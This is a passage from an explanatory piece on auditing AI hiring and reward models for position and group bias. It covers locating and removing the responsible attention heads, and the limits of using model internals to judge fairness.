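The study did not train any models on the scores, so how far these effects carry over into training remains unknown. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found significant position bias in every reward model it tested, with deviations of 2% to 28% depending on where the correct answer stood in a list. It did not trace this bias to the labels used in training.

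### What a located mechanism adds to an audit

An auditor can measure an order effect, or average it out, without knowing which heads cause it. Locating those heads helps show whether the order effect and a group bias share a mechanism. Suppose an auditor removes a hiring model's position heads and runs the crossed comparisons again. If the position term falls and the group term stays the same, the two effects are at least partly separate, and removing the heads leaves the group bias in place. If the group term changes too, the heads affect more than order, and removing them could create a new disparity between groups.

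Locating the mechanism can also help correct an order effect when the order can't easily be balanced. *One Bias After Another* reduced the differences between answer positions in three reward models by removing information that a probe had identified inside them. Part of the order effect may remain, as it did in the judge models, so an edited model still needs the behavioural test.

Failing to find attention heads that respond to an applicant's group is weak evidence that a model ignores the group, because MLPs or backup heads may carry the information.

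Analysing a model's internals can't settle whether an outcome is unfair. If two applicants are equally qualified and the software lists them in random order, an order effect works like a lottery and favours neither group. Some employers might accept that as a tie-breaker, while an applicant who lost for being listed second might not. If the order overrides a real difference in qualifications, the applicant has a stronger complaint, but judging it requires a standard for who is better qualified, and we can't get that from the model's activations. A model with no order effect could still reject one group's applicants in every comparison.
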